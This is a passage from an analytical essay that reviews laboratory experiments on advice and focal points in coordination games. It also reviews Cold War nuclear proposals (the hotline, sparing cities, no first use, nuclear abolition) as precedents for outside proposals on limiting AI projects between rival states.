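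Kuang and colleagues report that Brandts and MacLeod's subjects did not follow advice to play equilibria that game theorists call imperfect. Suppose that two players each choose Left or Right, and each wins a dollar if both choose Left but nothing otherwise. Both choosing Right is an equilibrium because neither player gains by switching alone. It is imperfect because a player who sees any chance that the other will choose Left does better by choosing Left too. Advice to choose Right could therefore work only if both players were certain that neither would depart from it.

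It is even harder to get players to follow a recommendation when each gains by letting the others contribute. In *Credible assignments can improve efficiency in laboratory public goods games*, Seely, Van Huyck and Battalio (2005) had groups of four play a repeated game in which they could contribute to a common pool. They found it difficult to get players to follow an announcement that assigned the best outcome for the group. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit nevertheless count the experiment as a success for announcements, because contributions rose and free-riding fell.

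### Reading the message aloud

In an experiment by Bangun, Chaudhuri, Prak and colleagues (2006), *Common and almost common knowledge of credible assignments in a coordination game*, players in pairs each chose between an option that paid more if both took it and a safer one that paid less. Without an announcement, most players failed to reach the better outcome. After an announcement recommending it, more than 90 per cent of pairs reached it. The announcement worked equally well whether it was common knowledge or almost common knowledge.

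Coordination breaks down more easily in larger groups. In the version of the minimum-effort game that Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit used, each member of a group picks a number from 1.1 to 1.7 and receives the lowest number anyone picked minus half of his own. If everyone picks 1.7, each earns 0.85, but if one member picks 1.1, those who picked 1.7 earn only 0.25. Picking 1.1 guarantees 0.55. In an earlier experiment on a similar game, with groups of 14 to 16 and numbers from 1 to 7, the lowest number never rose above 4 in any of the seven groups, and it never stayed above 1 for more than three rounds.

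Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit gave 210 students at the University of Auckland a sheet of paper telling them to choose the highest number. Everyone knew that everyone else had the same sheet, and in some sessions an assistant also read it aloud. Groups that stayed together overcame the coordination problem only when they heard the message as well as read it. When the experimenters reshuffled the groups between rounds, players reached the best outcome only if they were also paid a bonus for it, even when the message was read aloud.

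A report that two defence ministries have each downloaded is more like advice handed out on a sheet than advice read aloud. Each ministry may be fairly sure that the other has a copy, but not know whether anyone there takes it seriously. An official session where delegations from both countries hear the proposal would be closer to advice read aloud. Rival governments also resemble the groups that stayed together, the more favourable of the two conditions, because they face each other year after year. But a limit that binds several states may work only as well as the least careful state observes it, as in the minimum-effort game.

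### Advisers with something to gain

Kuang and colleagues tested whether an adviser's motives matter by adding a third player who did not choose an option. This player earned 5 points if the other two matched on the option worth 5 to each of them, and nothing otherwise. In one treatment, the third player advised the pair, and all the third players recommended the option that paid them. In another, the advice came from six students who had turned up for a cancelled experiment and received a fixed fee for their recommendation. Four of the six recommended the option worth 5, and the main comparison uses only the advice of those four.

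| Treatment | Players | Chose the option that paid the third player | Pairs that matched on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 18 | 61% | 33% |
| Advice from the third player | 32 | 63% | 31% |
| Advice from a neutral student | 32 | 81% | 75% |

Most players were willing to give up a point so that a stranger could have five, even before anyone advised them. The third player's advice barely increased this willingness, while the same words from a student with no stake more than doubled the proportion of pairs that matched. The difference between the two kinds of advice comes from the first round and is only just significant on a one-tailed test, which is more lenient than a two-tailed test. Eighteen players received the third player's advice in a second round, after playing without any, and 83 per cent of them chose what she recommended. The result therefore applies best to people meeting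 the problem for the first time.

To a suspicious reader, the head of an AI company who proposes rules for AI is in a position like the third player's. The experiment suggests that such a reader will discount the advice but not do the opposite out of spite, since self-interested advice did not make players less likely to choose the recommended option. Rival governments may be less forgiving than students, and they have no reason to want a foreign company to prosper.

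Wilson and Rhodes (1997) found that coordination improves when a leader suggests an action, but that the effect shrinks as the leader becomes more likely to gain by deceiving the followers. Cooper and colleagues, who summarise this result, also cite evidence that elected leaders do better than leaders chosen at random, an advantage that an author whom nobody chose lacks.

Their own experiment shows how biased advisers can keep people listening. It used the investment game from the previous section, in which an adviser sometimes gains from investments that leave the five investors no better off. The 690 participants at Florida State University formed 115 groups, each with one adviser and five investors. Each group played ten rounds without advice and then 20 rounds with it. The adviser saw an estimate of the investment's quality, which usually had an 80 per cent chance of being correct. Investors'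 earnings rose sharply once advice began.

The advisers usually did not recommend investments that were certain to harm the investors, and they often passed up sound ones that would pay off only if nearly everyone invested. Investors were more likely to follow advice to invest when it came less often. Advisers lost influence after a recommendation lost money, whether the investment was poor or too few people had followed the advice. An institute could similarly lose standing over a sound proposal that governments ignored.

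For the last 20 rounds, Cooper and colleagues moved each adviser to another group, whose members saw a summary of the adviser's record. Members were less willing to follow advisers who had given more bad advice. In a separate treatment, a computer recommended investing whenever its estimate was above zero, as a purely self-interested adviser would in a single round. Investors earned less with this adviser, and members of a group failed to make the same choice 41 per cent of the time, compared with 22 to 34 per cent in the other treatments.

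In another treatment, the investors saw the same estimate as the adviser, so the advice gave them no new information about the investment. They still responded strongly to it, evidently because each investor used it to predict what the other four would do. Governments with their own intelligence services may know more about a rival's datacenters than any think tank, but they could still use a public report as a common reference. However, of the changes meant to strengthen an adviser's influence, raising the accuracy of the estimate from 80 to 90 per cent had by far the largest effect.

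### Advice that favours one side

Schelling compared the white line down the middle of a road to a mediator. He wrote that the line could be well off centre before drivers on the narrower side would do better to ignore it. Anbarcı and colleagues tested how unequal a recommended outcome can be before people stop following the recommendation. Their 288 participants, mostly students in Istanbul, played games in pairs, in which one player got a larger prize than the other. A computer picked at random who should get the larger prize and recommended a choice to each player. The prizes were in Turkish lira, and one lira was worth between 30 and 45 US cents at the time.

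| Larger and smaller prize | Followed advice to take the larger | Followed advice to take the smaller | Implied matching without advice | Implied matching with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 7 | 92% | 84% | 48% | 79% |
| 13 and 7 | 87% | 79% | 47% | 71% |
| 10 and 4 | 94% | 67% | 43% | 65% |
| 7 and 1 | 91% | 58% | 36% | 57% |
| 10 and 1 | 87% | 47% | 32% | 48% |
| 13 and 1 | 92% | 41% | 30% | 42% |

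The last two columns are calculated from the players' choices, assuming random pairing. Players favoured by the advice nearly always followed it, whatever the prizes. The other players followed it less often as the gap between the prizes widened or as they had less to lose by disobeying, and with prizes of 13 and 1 most of them chose to risk getting nothing. Even then, advice raised the chance of a match by about 12 percentage points.

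The size of the smaller prize also mattered. In the three games where the prizes differed by 6, less favoured players followed the advice 79 per cent of the time when the smaller prize was 7, but 58 per cent when it was 1. A state that would do badly under a proposed line will therefore be more likely to accept it if it still has something substantial to lose. Players were also more likely to follow advice if following it would have worked in the previous round, so an early success could make states more likely to follow a proposal in later disputes.

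In some rounds, one member of each pair could choose to ask the computer for advice, and 78 per cent did. Players followed the advice more often in these rounds, which fits the view that an arbitrator needs the parties' consent. But these rounds always came last, so experience could also explain the difference. The players who had asked for the advice followed it no more often than their partners.

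The previous section described an intermediary who privately tells each of two states whether to hold back or press on. Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, tested this with a similar game in a laboratory and found that players were reluctant to follow some of the recommendations. Players did follow them when their opponents were robots that always obeyed, even if another person collected the robot's earnings. This suggests that the players were reluctant because they doubted a human partner would do as advised, not because they objected to the other side's gains.

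A later experiment complicates this. Aldama, Draganoff and Pahwa (2024), in *An experiment in the role of identity in fostering coordination*, recruited 838 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small jobs. Two players who both held back got 40 points each. If only one pressed on, that player got 50 and the other 10, and if both did, they got nothing. The experimenters told some participants that their partner shared their taste in modern painters, some that their partner had different taste, and some nothing. A fourth group played against a computer that always followed the advice. About three-quarters of participants followed the advice in every group, so about a quarter disobeyed it even when they knew the computer would follow it.

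Confusion may explain part of that quarter, although everyone had passed a quiz on the rules. Fiala reports an online experiment with 2,600 subjects in which recommending actions did no better than giving people full information, because too few followed the recommendations. Even fewer followed them when individual and group interests clashed, and most of those who did not follow them had misunderstood the policy. An official who misreads an elaborate deterrence scheme may likewise depart from it without meaning to, and the other side will have trouble telling the mistake from a deliberate violation.

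The content of the advice mattered more to Aldama's participants than the partner's identity. They were about 20 percentage points more willing to follow advice to hold back than advice to press on, although following advice to press on paid more. If the partner also followed advice, a player gained 10 points, or about 33 cents, by pressing on as advised, but less than one point by holding back as advised. People seem to find it easier to be restrained on a stranger's advice than to be aggressive on it. If officials are similar, an author who proposes mutual restraint will have an easier time than one who proposes threats.

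### Conspicuous labels when interests differ

Schelling thought that players would accept a small disadvantage to reach agreement, and most of his respondents did. A later experiment by Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) challenged this view. Two players had to choose the same slice of a pie cut into three, one of them a different colour. The odd slice helped them coordinate when their interests were identical, but much less when they wanted different slices.

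Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng (2022), in *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points*, tested whether a more conspicuous slice would restore the effect. They coloured one slice red and left the rest white, and varied the total from two to 11 so that the red slice stood out more as the number of white ones grew. Each of the 210 participants saw only one kind of pie. The table gives the chance that two players picked at random would match, and the payoffs for both choosing the red slice and for both choosing one particular white slice.

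| Payoffs on red slice | Payoffs on rival slice | 2 slices | 3 slices | 7 slices | 11 slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 58% | 71% | 84% | 85% |
| 10.1, 10 | 10, 10.1 | 50% | 57% | 63% | 61% |
| 15, 6 | 6, 15 | 49% | 42% | 50% | 57% |
| 10, 10 | 11, 11 | 93% | 68% | 57% | 59% |

With 11 slices, a conflict over one per cent of the payoff cut matching from 85 to 61 per cent. Making the conflict ninety times larger cut it by only four more percentage points. Players seem to stop treating the red slice as the obvious answer once they have any reason to wonder which slice the other player prefers. States rarely have identical interests in where a limit falls, so the lower rows are probably a better guide to diplomacy than the first. Making the slice more conspicuous raised matching slightly in the second and third rows.

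In the last row, the red slice made matching harder. Both players earned the most from the same white slice, and with only two slices they nearly always chose it. As the red slice became more conspicuous, more players chose it instead, and the chance of a match fell by about a third. A well-publicised proposal could similarly distract two governments from a better arrangement they might otherwise have found.

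A second experiment, with 98 participants, was more encouraging. These players played with pies of every size, and in nearly every game they chose the red slice more often than players in the first experiment had. With two slices and payoffs of 15 and 6, the rate was 66 per cent, up from 54 per cent. There was no difference at the start, but one grew with practice, even though players did not learn their results until the end. Rojo Arjona and colleagues suggest that players who had recognised the red slice as a solution in the larger pies applied the idea to the smaller ones. Governments that have settled one dispute by adopting a conspicuous line might also adopt one more readily the next time.

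### Whether publicity is enough

A proposal has an argument, an author and an audience that knows it has appeared. The experiment in *The Power of Sunspots* by Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer (2017) removes the argument and the author. Two players each picked a number from 0 to 100 and lost money according to the square of the distance between their numbers. With no guidance, 50 is the safest choice, because it can never be more than 50 away from the other player's number. Then a random signal appeared, either 0 or 100, which had no bearing on the payoffs.

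When both players saw the same public signal, they reliably learned to pick the number it showed. Without any training, they gave up the safe middle number for a randomly chosen extreme. Making the signal public was therefore enough to create a focal point in a game where neither player cared which number they agreed on. However, Duffy and Fisher (2005) had found that random announcements guide players only if the wording clearly relates to the choice they face, so an author who wants to create a focal point needs at least to name a line that officials can recognise on a map or in a treaty.

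The public signal's effect weakened once the players also received private signals. Some players then followed their private signal, so the pair did not fully coordinate, while others settled on numbers closer to 50. In some groups the public signal lost all its influence. Governments constantly receive private advice from their own analysts and allies, and a public report has to compete with it. Private signals could also guide behaviour without a public one if the two players' signals nearly always matched, although in theory the players should have ignored them. Similarly, two governments whose advisers read the same journals could drift towards the same line without any single prominent proposal.

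Publicity has less influence when players have a clearly better alternative. Fehr and colleagues cite an experiment by Beugnot and others in which random signals had no effect when one outcome was both the best and the safest for everyone. Another experiment they cite found that such signals could keep players at an outcome that was worse for all of them. The studies of advice suggest a reason for these mixed results. People who care which outcome they reach also consider who is speaking and what he wants, as Kuang's players did, and there are no motives to suspect behind a random number.

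### From students to governments

The sums in these experiments were small, averaging about $7 or $8 for Kuang's students and $2.29 for Aldama's participants. Larger prizes may not be enough to make people set aside their differences and coordinate. Rojo Arjona and colleagues cite an experiment by Parravano and Poulsen (2015) that varied the size of the payoffs and still found that conflicts of interest weakened focal points. No laboratory can match the stakes of avoiding a war, however. With that much at stake, a government might accept an unfavourable line that a student would reject for a few lira, or it might refuse to rely on any line it could not verify.

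In most of these games, the players also knew what every outcome was worth to both sides, though Cooper's investors had to choose without knowing the quality of the investment. A state considering a limit on AI projects has to guess how much its rival would gain by breaking it, and may not be sure what it would gain itself. It may also be unable to see what the rival has chosen, since a datacenter can be kept secret, whereas Anbarcı's players saw their partner's choice after every round. Governments, unlike individual students, decide through ministries that may disagree about what the other side expects. The experiments are better evidence about the direction of an effect, such as the damage an adviser's stake does, than about its size between states.

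These experiments provide the weakest evidence on threats. In none of the games described above does one player threaten another and then have to decide whether to carry out the threat when doing so would leave her worse off. A player who ignores advice forfeits a prize, but nobody punishes her for it. The nearest evidence comes from Brandts and MacLeod, who also tested two-stage games and found support for the view that subgame perfect equilibria are stable. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if every player would still want to make the planned choice when the moment came, which rules out equilibria that depend on empty threats. Their finding fits the expectation that outsiders can recommend a threat that a player would willingly carry out, but cannot make a threat credible if she would rather drop it.

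People sometimes punish others at their own expense without any advice. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept the offer or reject it, leaving both with nothing. Anbarcı and colleagues note that some players reject small but positive offers, giving up a little money to deny the proposer more. An experiment on deterrence by outside authors would have to combine such costly refusals with advice. The second player could threaten in advance to reject anything below a stated share, and a neutral adviser could publicly endorse the threat in half the sessions. If proposers offered more in those sessions, and second players carried out the threat no less often when proposers tested it, the endorsement would have made the threat more credible.

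## Nuclear proposals that governments took up or refused, 1958 to 2010

No one has run that experiment, but during the nuclear age people who commanded no forces, or no longer commanded any, sometimes urged an arrangement on governments that did. The four proposals below all came from the American side, unlike the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both blocs. The last column gives the highest level each proposal reached on the adoption scale.

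| Proposal | Authors' official channel | Did it need the adversary's agreement? | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A direct line between Washington and Moscow, 1958–63 | Schelling advised officials; Jess Gorkin, a magazine editor, held no post | Yes | 4, built into an agreement |
| Sparing cities in a nuclear war, 1961–62 | William Kaufmann briefed the defence secretary | Yes, if American cities were to survive too | 5, declared as a threat, then dropped |
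| No first use of nuclear weapons, 1982 | Four former officials, all out of office | No, but it needed the agreement of allies | 2, discussed |
| A world free of nuclear weapons, 2007 | Four former officials with access to both American parties | Yes | 3, wording borrowed |

### The hotline

In March 1960, Jess Gorkin, the editor of the Sunday newspaper magazine *Parade*, printed an open letter to President Eisenhower and the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev. Gorkin asked for a telephone line between the two leaders, open day and night with interpreters standing by, to prevent an accidental war (quoted in Thacher 1990, *Crisis Communications Between Superpowers*). Thousands of readers wrote in support. Gorkin also appealed personally to Khrushchev and to both candidates in that year's presidential election, and all three publicly backed the idea.

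Historians disagree about Schelling's part in creating the hotline. Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, say that Schelling and Gorkin first proposed it to American officials in 1958. Thacher writes that Schelling, while working for the Defense Department, raised it in 1961 with Henry Owen, a State Department planner. Owen won over Gerard Smith, who headed the department's policy planning staff and then pressed for the idea inside the government. But Smith left that post in January 1961, so Schelling probably approached Owen earlier than Thacher says.

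Schelling's published case for quick communication was broader than Gorkin's. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), he argued that accidents do not cause wars, because someone still has to decide to start one. After a false alarm, both sides might go on extraordinary alert, and neither would dare to relax first. They would then need a way to negotiate quickly and to have thought beforehand about what each could accept. The best account he could find of such a moment was a paperback thriller, *Red Alert*, which ends with the American and Russian governments bargaining at the last minute.

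The CIA's *Implications of a Direct Telephone Link* (April 1961) considered what would happen if a single missile or bomber escaped control. The analysts thought the other side would probably believe a warning call, since nobody would choose to begin a war by sending one weapon and announcing it. An assurance that an alert was purely defensive would be much harder to believe, because an attacker would say the same thing. They added that governments in a crisis often keep their intentions vague on purpose, and that a direct line might lead one side to demand clarifications the other did not want to give. They still expected Khrushchev to favour the link, partly for the prestige it would bring him.

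According to Simon and Simon, Secretary of State Dean Rusk recommended that Kennedy propose the line at the Vienna summit in June 1961, but nobody raised it there. The United States formally proposed a link in April 1962, and in June the Soviet Union submitted a draft treaty that included one. Negotiations then stalled. Thacher writes that the Russians would discuss the link only as part of general disarmament, and that some in Washington opposed it too. State Department officials feared that the president would talk to the Soviet leader behind their backs, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned of Russian tricks, and the John Birch Society, an anti-communist group, organised a letter-writing campaign of its own.

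Kennedy showed little urgency. On 23 July 1962, a reporter asked whether he had plans for a direct telephone line to Khrushchev. According to Realtime 1960s' *President Kennedy Wants No Direct Telephone Line to Khrushchev*, he replied that he had not set one up and that the problem was a difference of viewpoint, not communications. His own diplomats had proposed the idea in Geneva three months earlier.

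During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, some messages between the Kremlin and the White House took as long as seven hours, Time reported, and the Soviet government ended up announcing the withdrawal of its missiles over public radio. According to Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020), the United States submitted a working paper on 12 December that again proposed a hotline, and the Soviet Union accepted on 5 April 1963. The acceptance surprised officials in Washington, who attributed it to the crisis. The two governments signed the agreement on 20 June, and the line opened at the end of August.

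The idea and the American offer both predated the crisis, which changed the Soviet position. Negotiators separated the link from the disarmament package in which it had been stuck. Each government also knew that the crisis had frightened the other as well. Schelling had predicted something like this in his essay. He saw no urgency about arms control on either side, but thought a false alarm or misunderstanding that brought both to the brink of war would change that.

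Kennedy gave Gorkin some of the credit. This Day in Quotes reproduces part of an April 1963 letter in which he thanked the editor and called the campaign an example of the most constructive side of a free press. The letter is weak evidence of Gorkin's influence, because a president has good reason to thank an editor with millions of readers. Kennedy's answer to the reporter the previous July also suggests that more than two years of campaigning had not made the line a priority. Gorkin did make the idea familiar to both leaders before they needed it. If nobody had, officials would probably still have thought of it after the Cuban missile crisis, though perhaps not within two months.

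The governments also replaced the telephone Gorkin had asked for with a teletype, a machine that prints typed messages sent over a wire, because leaders speaking through interpreters might be hasty or misunderstand each other. The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. The agreement put the proposal at level 4 and required neither side to threaten anyone. The agreement solved a problem of convergence, since both leaders wanted a quick way to reach each other and only had to settle on one.

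The hotline did not make a leader's words more believable, as the two governments discovered during the Six-Day War of June 1967. Miller quotes a message in which the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, warned President Johnson that Soviet military action might bring the two countries into a clash and lead to a "grave catastrophe" if Israel did not stop fighting within hours. The teletype delivered the threat quickly, but Johnson moved the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast to show that he would not give way.

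### Sparing cities

The war plan that the Kennedy administration inherited called for a massive attack on the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China. William Kaufmann, an analyst at RAND, proposed instead that American forces strike military targets first and hold enough weapons in reserve to destroy Soviet cities later. Soviet leaders would then have a reason to spare American cities, because their own cities would still be standing. This is Schelling's argument that the power to hurt works best when held in reserve, applied to a war that has already begun.

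Alain Enthoven and Charles Hitch, two economists who had moved from RAND to the Pentagon, arranged for Kaufmann to brief Robert McNamara, the new defence secretary, on the proposal on 10 February 1961. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, describes the concept as new to McNamara but not to RAND, where Kaufmann had built on the work of Bernard Brodie. Li (2016), in a thesis that draws on Kaufmann's papers, argues that McNamara's support gave the RAND civilians their independence inside the military establishment. By the time the proposal became policy, Kaufmann was helping to write McNamara's speeches, so he was hardly an outsider.

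Some of the evidence for Kaufmann's influence comes from Kaufmann himself. He published a book on McNamara's strategy in 1964, which Brodie (1965), another participant in these events, reviewed from RAND in *A Review of William W. Kaufmann's The McNamara Strategy*. In a later interview, Kaufmann said that Kennedy had approved McNamara's speech on sparing cities over the objections of his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy. The State Department's published records lend this some support. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VIII* reports that the White House thought an earlier Pentagon draft on military policy did not deal adequately with the problems of counterforce, the strategy of aiming at an enemy's weapons. This is evidence of doubts in the White House, but not of what Bundy told Kennedy about the speech.

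McNamara announced the policy at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor in June 1962. He had already explained it in secret to NATO ministers in Athens. McNamara's "No Cities" Speech (1962) stated that if the Soviet Union launched a nuclear attack on the alliance, the main American aim should be the "destruction of the enemy's military forces, not of his civilian population". This is level 5, because a defence secretary was telling an adversary how the United States would fight.

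The proposal contained two ideas. The first was that the threat of a limited strike would be easier to believe than a threat to kill hundreds of millions of people. This required only American weapons and plans. The second was that both sides would spare cities, which required Soviet cooperation. "No cities" was as simple as the "no gas" rule of the Second World War, and in principle each side could have adopted it without talks.

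Soviet leaders rejected the strategy. Khrushchev attacked the speech in July 1962 as an attempt to make nuclear war acceptable, and Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky, a former chief of the general staff, called the strategy suicidal in the Soviet army's newspaper. They had good reason. The Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States, while the Americans had several times as many weapons that could reach the Soviet Union. An exchange limited to military targets would have disarmed the weaker side and left its cities under threat. In Anbarcı's experiment, players who got the smaller prize often disobeyed the recommendation, even though they gained something by following it. It is hard to see what Moscow would have gained. Many military bases also stood close to cities, so a Soviet commander might not have been able to tell a restrained strike from an unrestrained one.

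McNamara's allies were angry too, because the same speech dismissed small independent nuclear forces as dangerous and not credible. Shapley (1993) writes in the biography *Promise and Power* that McNamara backed away from the policy almost as soon as he had announced it, starting when London and Paris reacted with outrage. At home, the Air Force cited the doctrine in its requests for more missiles, since every new Soviet missile was another target.

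Journalists were slower to notice the retreat. In December 1962, Alsop explained the "Doctrine of Controlled Response" to readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* in *The Alternatives to Total War*, telling them that it had cost billions of dollars and might one day save millions of American lives. A Soviet analyst who relied on the magazine would have learned about a policy that was already being abandoned.

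By the mid-1960s, McNamara was judging American forces by "assured destruction", the ability to destroy a large part of the Soviet population and industry even after a surprise attack. In his *Mutual Deterrence* speech, McNamara (1967) presented that ability as the foundation of American policy. His revised war plan still included options for withholding attacks on cities. After Kaufmann's idea was no longer declared policy, it therefore survived as instructions to American commanders, which did not require Soviet agreement.

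### No first use

*Nuclear Weapons and the Atlantic Alliance*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in the spring of 1982, asked NATO to give up its threat to use nuclear weapons first. McNamara and Bundy wrote it, twenty years after Ann Arbor, with two other former officials: George Kennan, the diplomat who had devised the policy of containing the Soviet Union, and Gerard Smith, who had led the American team that negotiated the first strategic arms agreement with Moscow.

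NATO's policy was to defend Western Europe with conventional forces if it could, and to use nuclear weapons first if it could not. In 1982, McGeorge Bundy, George Kennan, Robert McNamara and Gerard Smith argued in *Foreign Affairs* that nobody had given a persuasive reason to expect even the smallest use of nuclear weapons to stay limited. They concluded that the threat of first use was losing credibility, because carrying it out would probably destroy the country that made it. They wanted the alliance to strengthen its conventional forces and to study a policy of using nuclear weapons only if the other side used them first.

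Secretary of State Alexander Haig rejected no first use in a speech that April. He said its supporters seldom proposed bringing back the draft, tripling the armed forces and putting the economy on a wartime footing. In the next issue of *Foreign Affairs*, four West Germans replied to the proposal: Karl Kaiser, who directed a foreign policy research institute; Georg Leber, a former defence minister; Alois Mertes, a Christian Democrat member of parliament; and Franz-Josef Schulze, a retired general who had held a senior NATO command. They argued that it would free the Soviet Union from the risk of nuclear war if it attacked Western Europe, making a conventional war more likely. They also thought it would destroy European confidence that Americans shared Europe's danger.

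The two groups disagreed about how believable a threat has to be. In the sabotage game, the challenger held back only if it thought the defender more likely than not to act. But suppose the Soviet Union would gain 2 from an attack that met no nuclear response and lose 1,000 from one that did. It would then expect to lose by attacking if the chance of a nuclear response were above about 0.2 per cent. The Germans could accept that NATO would probably never use nuclear weapons first and still believe that the threat deterred an attack. The Americans worried more that a war might begin anyway, through a crisis or a mistake, and that the policy might then push commanders to use the weapons early.

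NATO refused the no-first-use proposal. At their Bonn summit in June 1982, its leaders declared that none of the alliance's weapons would ever be used except in response to attack. This pledge ruled out starting a war but left NATO free to use nuclear weapons first if it was attacked. The proposal had provoked a response from a secretary of state and a long public argument, but it stayed at level 2. NATO could have adopted it without Soviet agreement, but it needed the agreement of West Germany, because the front line ran through that country.

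Moscow made the pledge instead. Five days after the Bonn declaration, the Soviet foreign minister read the United Nations a message from Leonid Brezhnev promising that the Soviet Union would not be the first to use nuclear weapons. The *Foreign Affairs* article deserves little credit, because the Soviet bloc had been proposing agreements of this kind for years. Western governments dismissed the promise as propaganda, and East German military papers that came to light after the Cold War showed that Warsaw Pact forces had rehearsed using nuclear weapons early. Russia dropped the pledge in 1993. Such a promise is not credible unless a government also changes its forces, and NATO would have faced the same suspicion if it had made the pledge while keeping about 6,000 American nuclear warheads in Western Europe.

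McNamara went further in 1983, writing in *Foreign Affairs* that he had privately advised both Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances, and that he believed they had accepted his advice. Weapons and Warfare repeats the claim about Kennedy as fact. But in a magazine interview in March 1962, Kennedy said that in some circumstances the United States might have to take the initiative. He may have said this to deter Moscow while telling McNamara something different, and a private conversation is difficult to check. If the two presidents did accept the advice, their restraint did nothing to reassure Soviet leaders, who did not know about it.

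The claim also shows how a former official can affect a threat's credibility without controlling any forces. McNamara reported that two presidents had never meant to carry out NATO's threat, and a Soviet reader had reason to take the man who had run the Pentagon seriously. Such an author can damage credibility more easily than create it, since a former official who vouches for a government's resolve will sound like its spokesman.

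### A world free of nuclear weapons

On 4 January 2007, the *Wall Street Journal* published *A World Free of Nuclear Weapons*, by two Republican former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, and two Democrats, former defence secretary William Perry and former Senate Armed Services Committee chairman Sam Nunn. They argued that deterrence was becoming more dangerous as more states, and perhaps terrorists, acquired the bomb. They asked the United States to adopt the goal of abolition and to work with other nuclear powers on a series of steps towards it.

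The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had already committed its members to pursue disarmament, and Ronald Reagan had discussed abolishing nuclear weapons with Mikhail Gorbachev at Reykjavik in 1986, when Shultz was his secretary of state. The four authors made abolition respectable for politicians who feared looking weak. Barack Obama endorsed the goal as a candidate in October 2007, and John McCain, his Republican opponent, said in May 2008 that he shared Reagan's dream of abolishing the weapons. The article's arguments could not have achieved this alone. It also helped that readers in both parties could point to a senior figure from their own side who supported the goal.

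In Prague on 5 April 2009, President Obama committed the United States to seeking a world without nuclear weapons. He said this might not happen in his lifetime, and that the country would keep a safe and effective arsenal as long as such weapons existed. He received the four authors at the White House in May. In September, the United Nations Security Council, with Obama in the chair and Russia and China voting in favour, resolved to create the conditions for a world without nuclear weapons. The resolution counts as level 3 for several governments, though it did not require any of them to give up weapons.

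The Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's statement of nuclear policy, appeared in April 2010 and gives a better measure of what the article achieved.

| Step urged in 2007 | American policy in 2010 |
|---|---|
| Give leaders more warning time by changing the posture of deployed weapons | Land-based missiles stayed on alert and submarines at sea |
| Cut nuclear forces substantially in all states that have them | A treaty with Russia limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads |
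| Eliminate short-range weapons designed for use near the front | The Navy retired its nuclear cruise missile, but the Air Force kept aircraft able to carry nuclear bombs in Europe |
| Win Senate approval for the treaty banning nuclear tests | Obama promised to pursue it, but the Senate did not vote |

In the review, the administration also said the United States would not use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that complied with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It considered declaring that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons was to deter nuclear attack, which would have come close to the 1982 proposal. Instead, it called deterring nuclear attack their "fundamental role" and put off the stronger declaration until conditions allowed it. To win Senate votes for the treaty with Russia, the administration then promised to spend more than $80 billion over ten years on the laboratories and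 factories that maintain the warheads.

Even the treaty is weak evidence of the article's influence. The previous agreement on strategic weapons was due to expire in December 2009, so any president would have had to decide what should replace it, and Washington and Moscow had been limiting these weapons together since the 1970s. Not all of the article's authors pressed for haste. Perry chaired a congressional commission that reported in May 2009 that the conditions for abolition did not exist, and that creating them would require a fundamental change in world politics.

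To abolish nuclear weapons, states must converge on that goal and believe one another's promises to disarm. Every nuclear state might be safer if all of them disarmed, but each would have to trust that no other was hiding a few bombs, since the last state to keep any would have an enormous advantage. The 2007 article gave governments a common goal, but only inspections, which they would have to negotiate and pay for themselves, could give them reason to believe one another as they disarmed.

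### Proposals that nobody remembers

These four cases show that an outsider's idea can end up in an agreement or a defence secretary's speech, but not how often that happens. Historians study the hotline because governments built it. The two *Foreign Affairs* articles and the *Wall Street Journal* piece are well known partly because their authors were already famous. Historians rarely write about pamphlets that no minister read, so most proposals at level 1 have been forgotten.

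The effect on any estimate could be large. If 20 serious proposals of this kind appeared during the Cold War and two of them reached level 4 or 5, the rate would be 10 per cent. If there were 600 proposals, it would be a third of one per cent, and the historical record of the two successes would look the same. Someone could get closer to an answer by tracing every nuclear proposal in a journal over several years, including the forgotten ones. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* for 1960 would be a good place to begin, since Schelling's essay on accidental war first appeared there that September.

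In the same essay, Schelling also proposed a standby corps of observers whom either side could invite, in an emergency, to verify that it was not preparing an attack. The 1963 hotline agreement provided for a teletype but no observers. A historian who started with the hotline and worked backwards would conclude that Schelling's idea had succeeded, and could easily miss his proposal for observers.

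People also claim credit for proposals that succeed, which makes the adopted proposals look more like the work of authors than they were. In the case of the hotline, Gorkin had a letter from the president, Schelling had contacts in the State Department, and Rusk had recommended the idea before the Vienna summit. If the Soviet Union had rejected the hotline in April 1963, few people would now be arguing over whether the idea dated from 1958 or 1961.

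The cases also don't show whether an official channel determines which proposals governments take up. Kaufmann had the most direct access, and his proposal reached the highest level, but he was also the only author whose main request a single government could carry out by changing its own plans. The other leading authors were prominent too, and even Gorkin reached millions of homes every Sunday. A fair test would need good proposals by obscure authors, which are the hardest to find.

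## Proposals written by groups of experts from several states

Soviet leaders read the plan for sparing cities as a scheme to help the United States win a nuclear war, partly because only Americans had written it. An author can try to avoid that suspicion by writing with someone from the rival state. In the experiment by Kuang and colleagues, pairs coordinated on a neutral student's advice far more often than on advice from someone who stood to profit. A text signed by experts from both rival states should look less as if it were written for one government, though each government may still wonder whom the foreign signatories speak for.

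Such groups usually work through Track II dialogue. *International AI safety dialogues*, an IAPS guide for organisers, recommends that participants in AI dialogues come from at least American and Chinese institutions, that most have a technical background, and that none officially represent a government. Because participants cannot commit their governments, they can explore ideas that a diplomat would have to refuse, but their governments can also ignore whatever they agree.

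### How Moscow came to accept limits on missile defence

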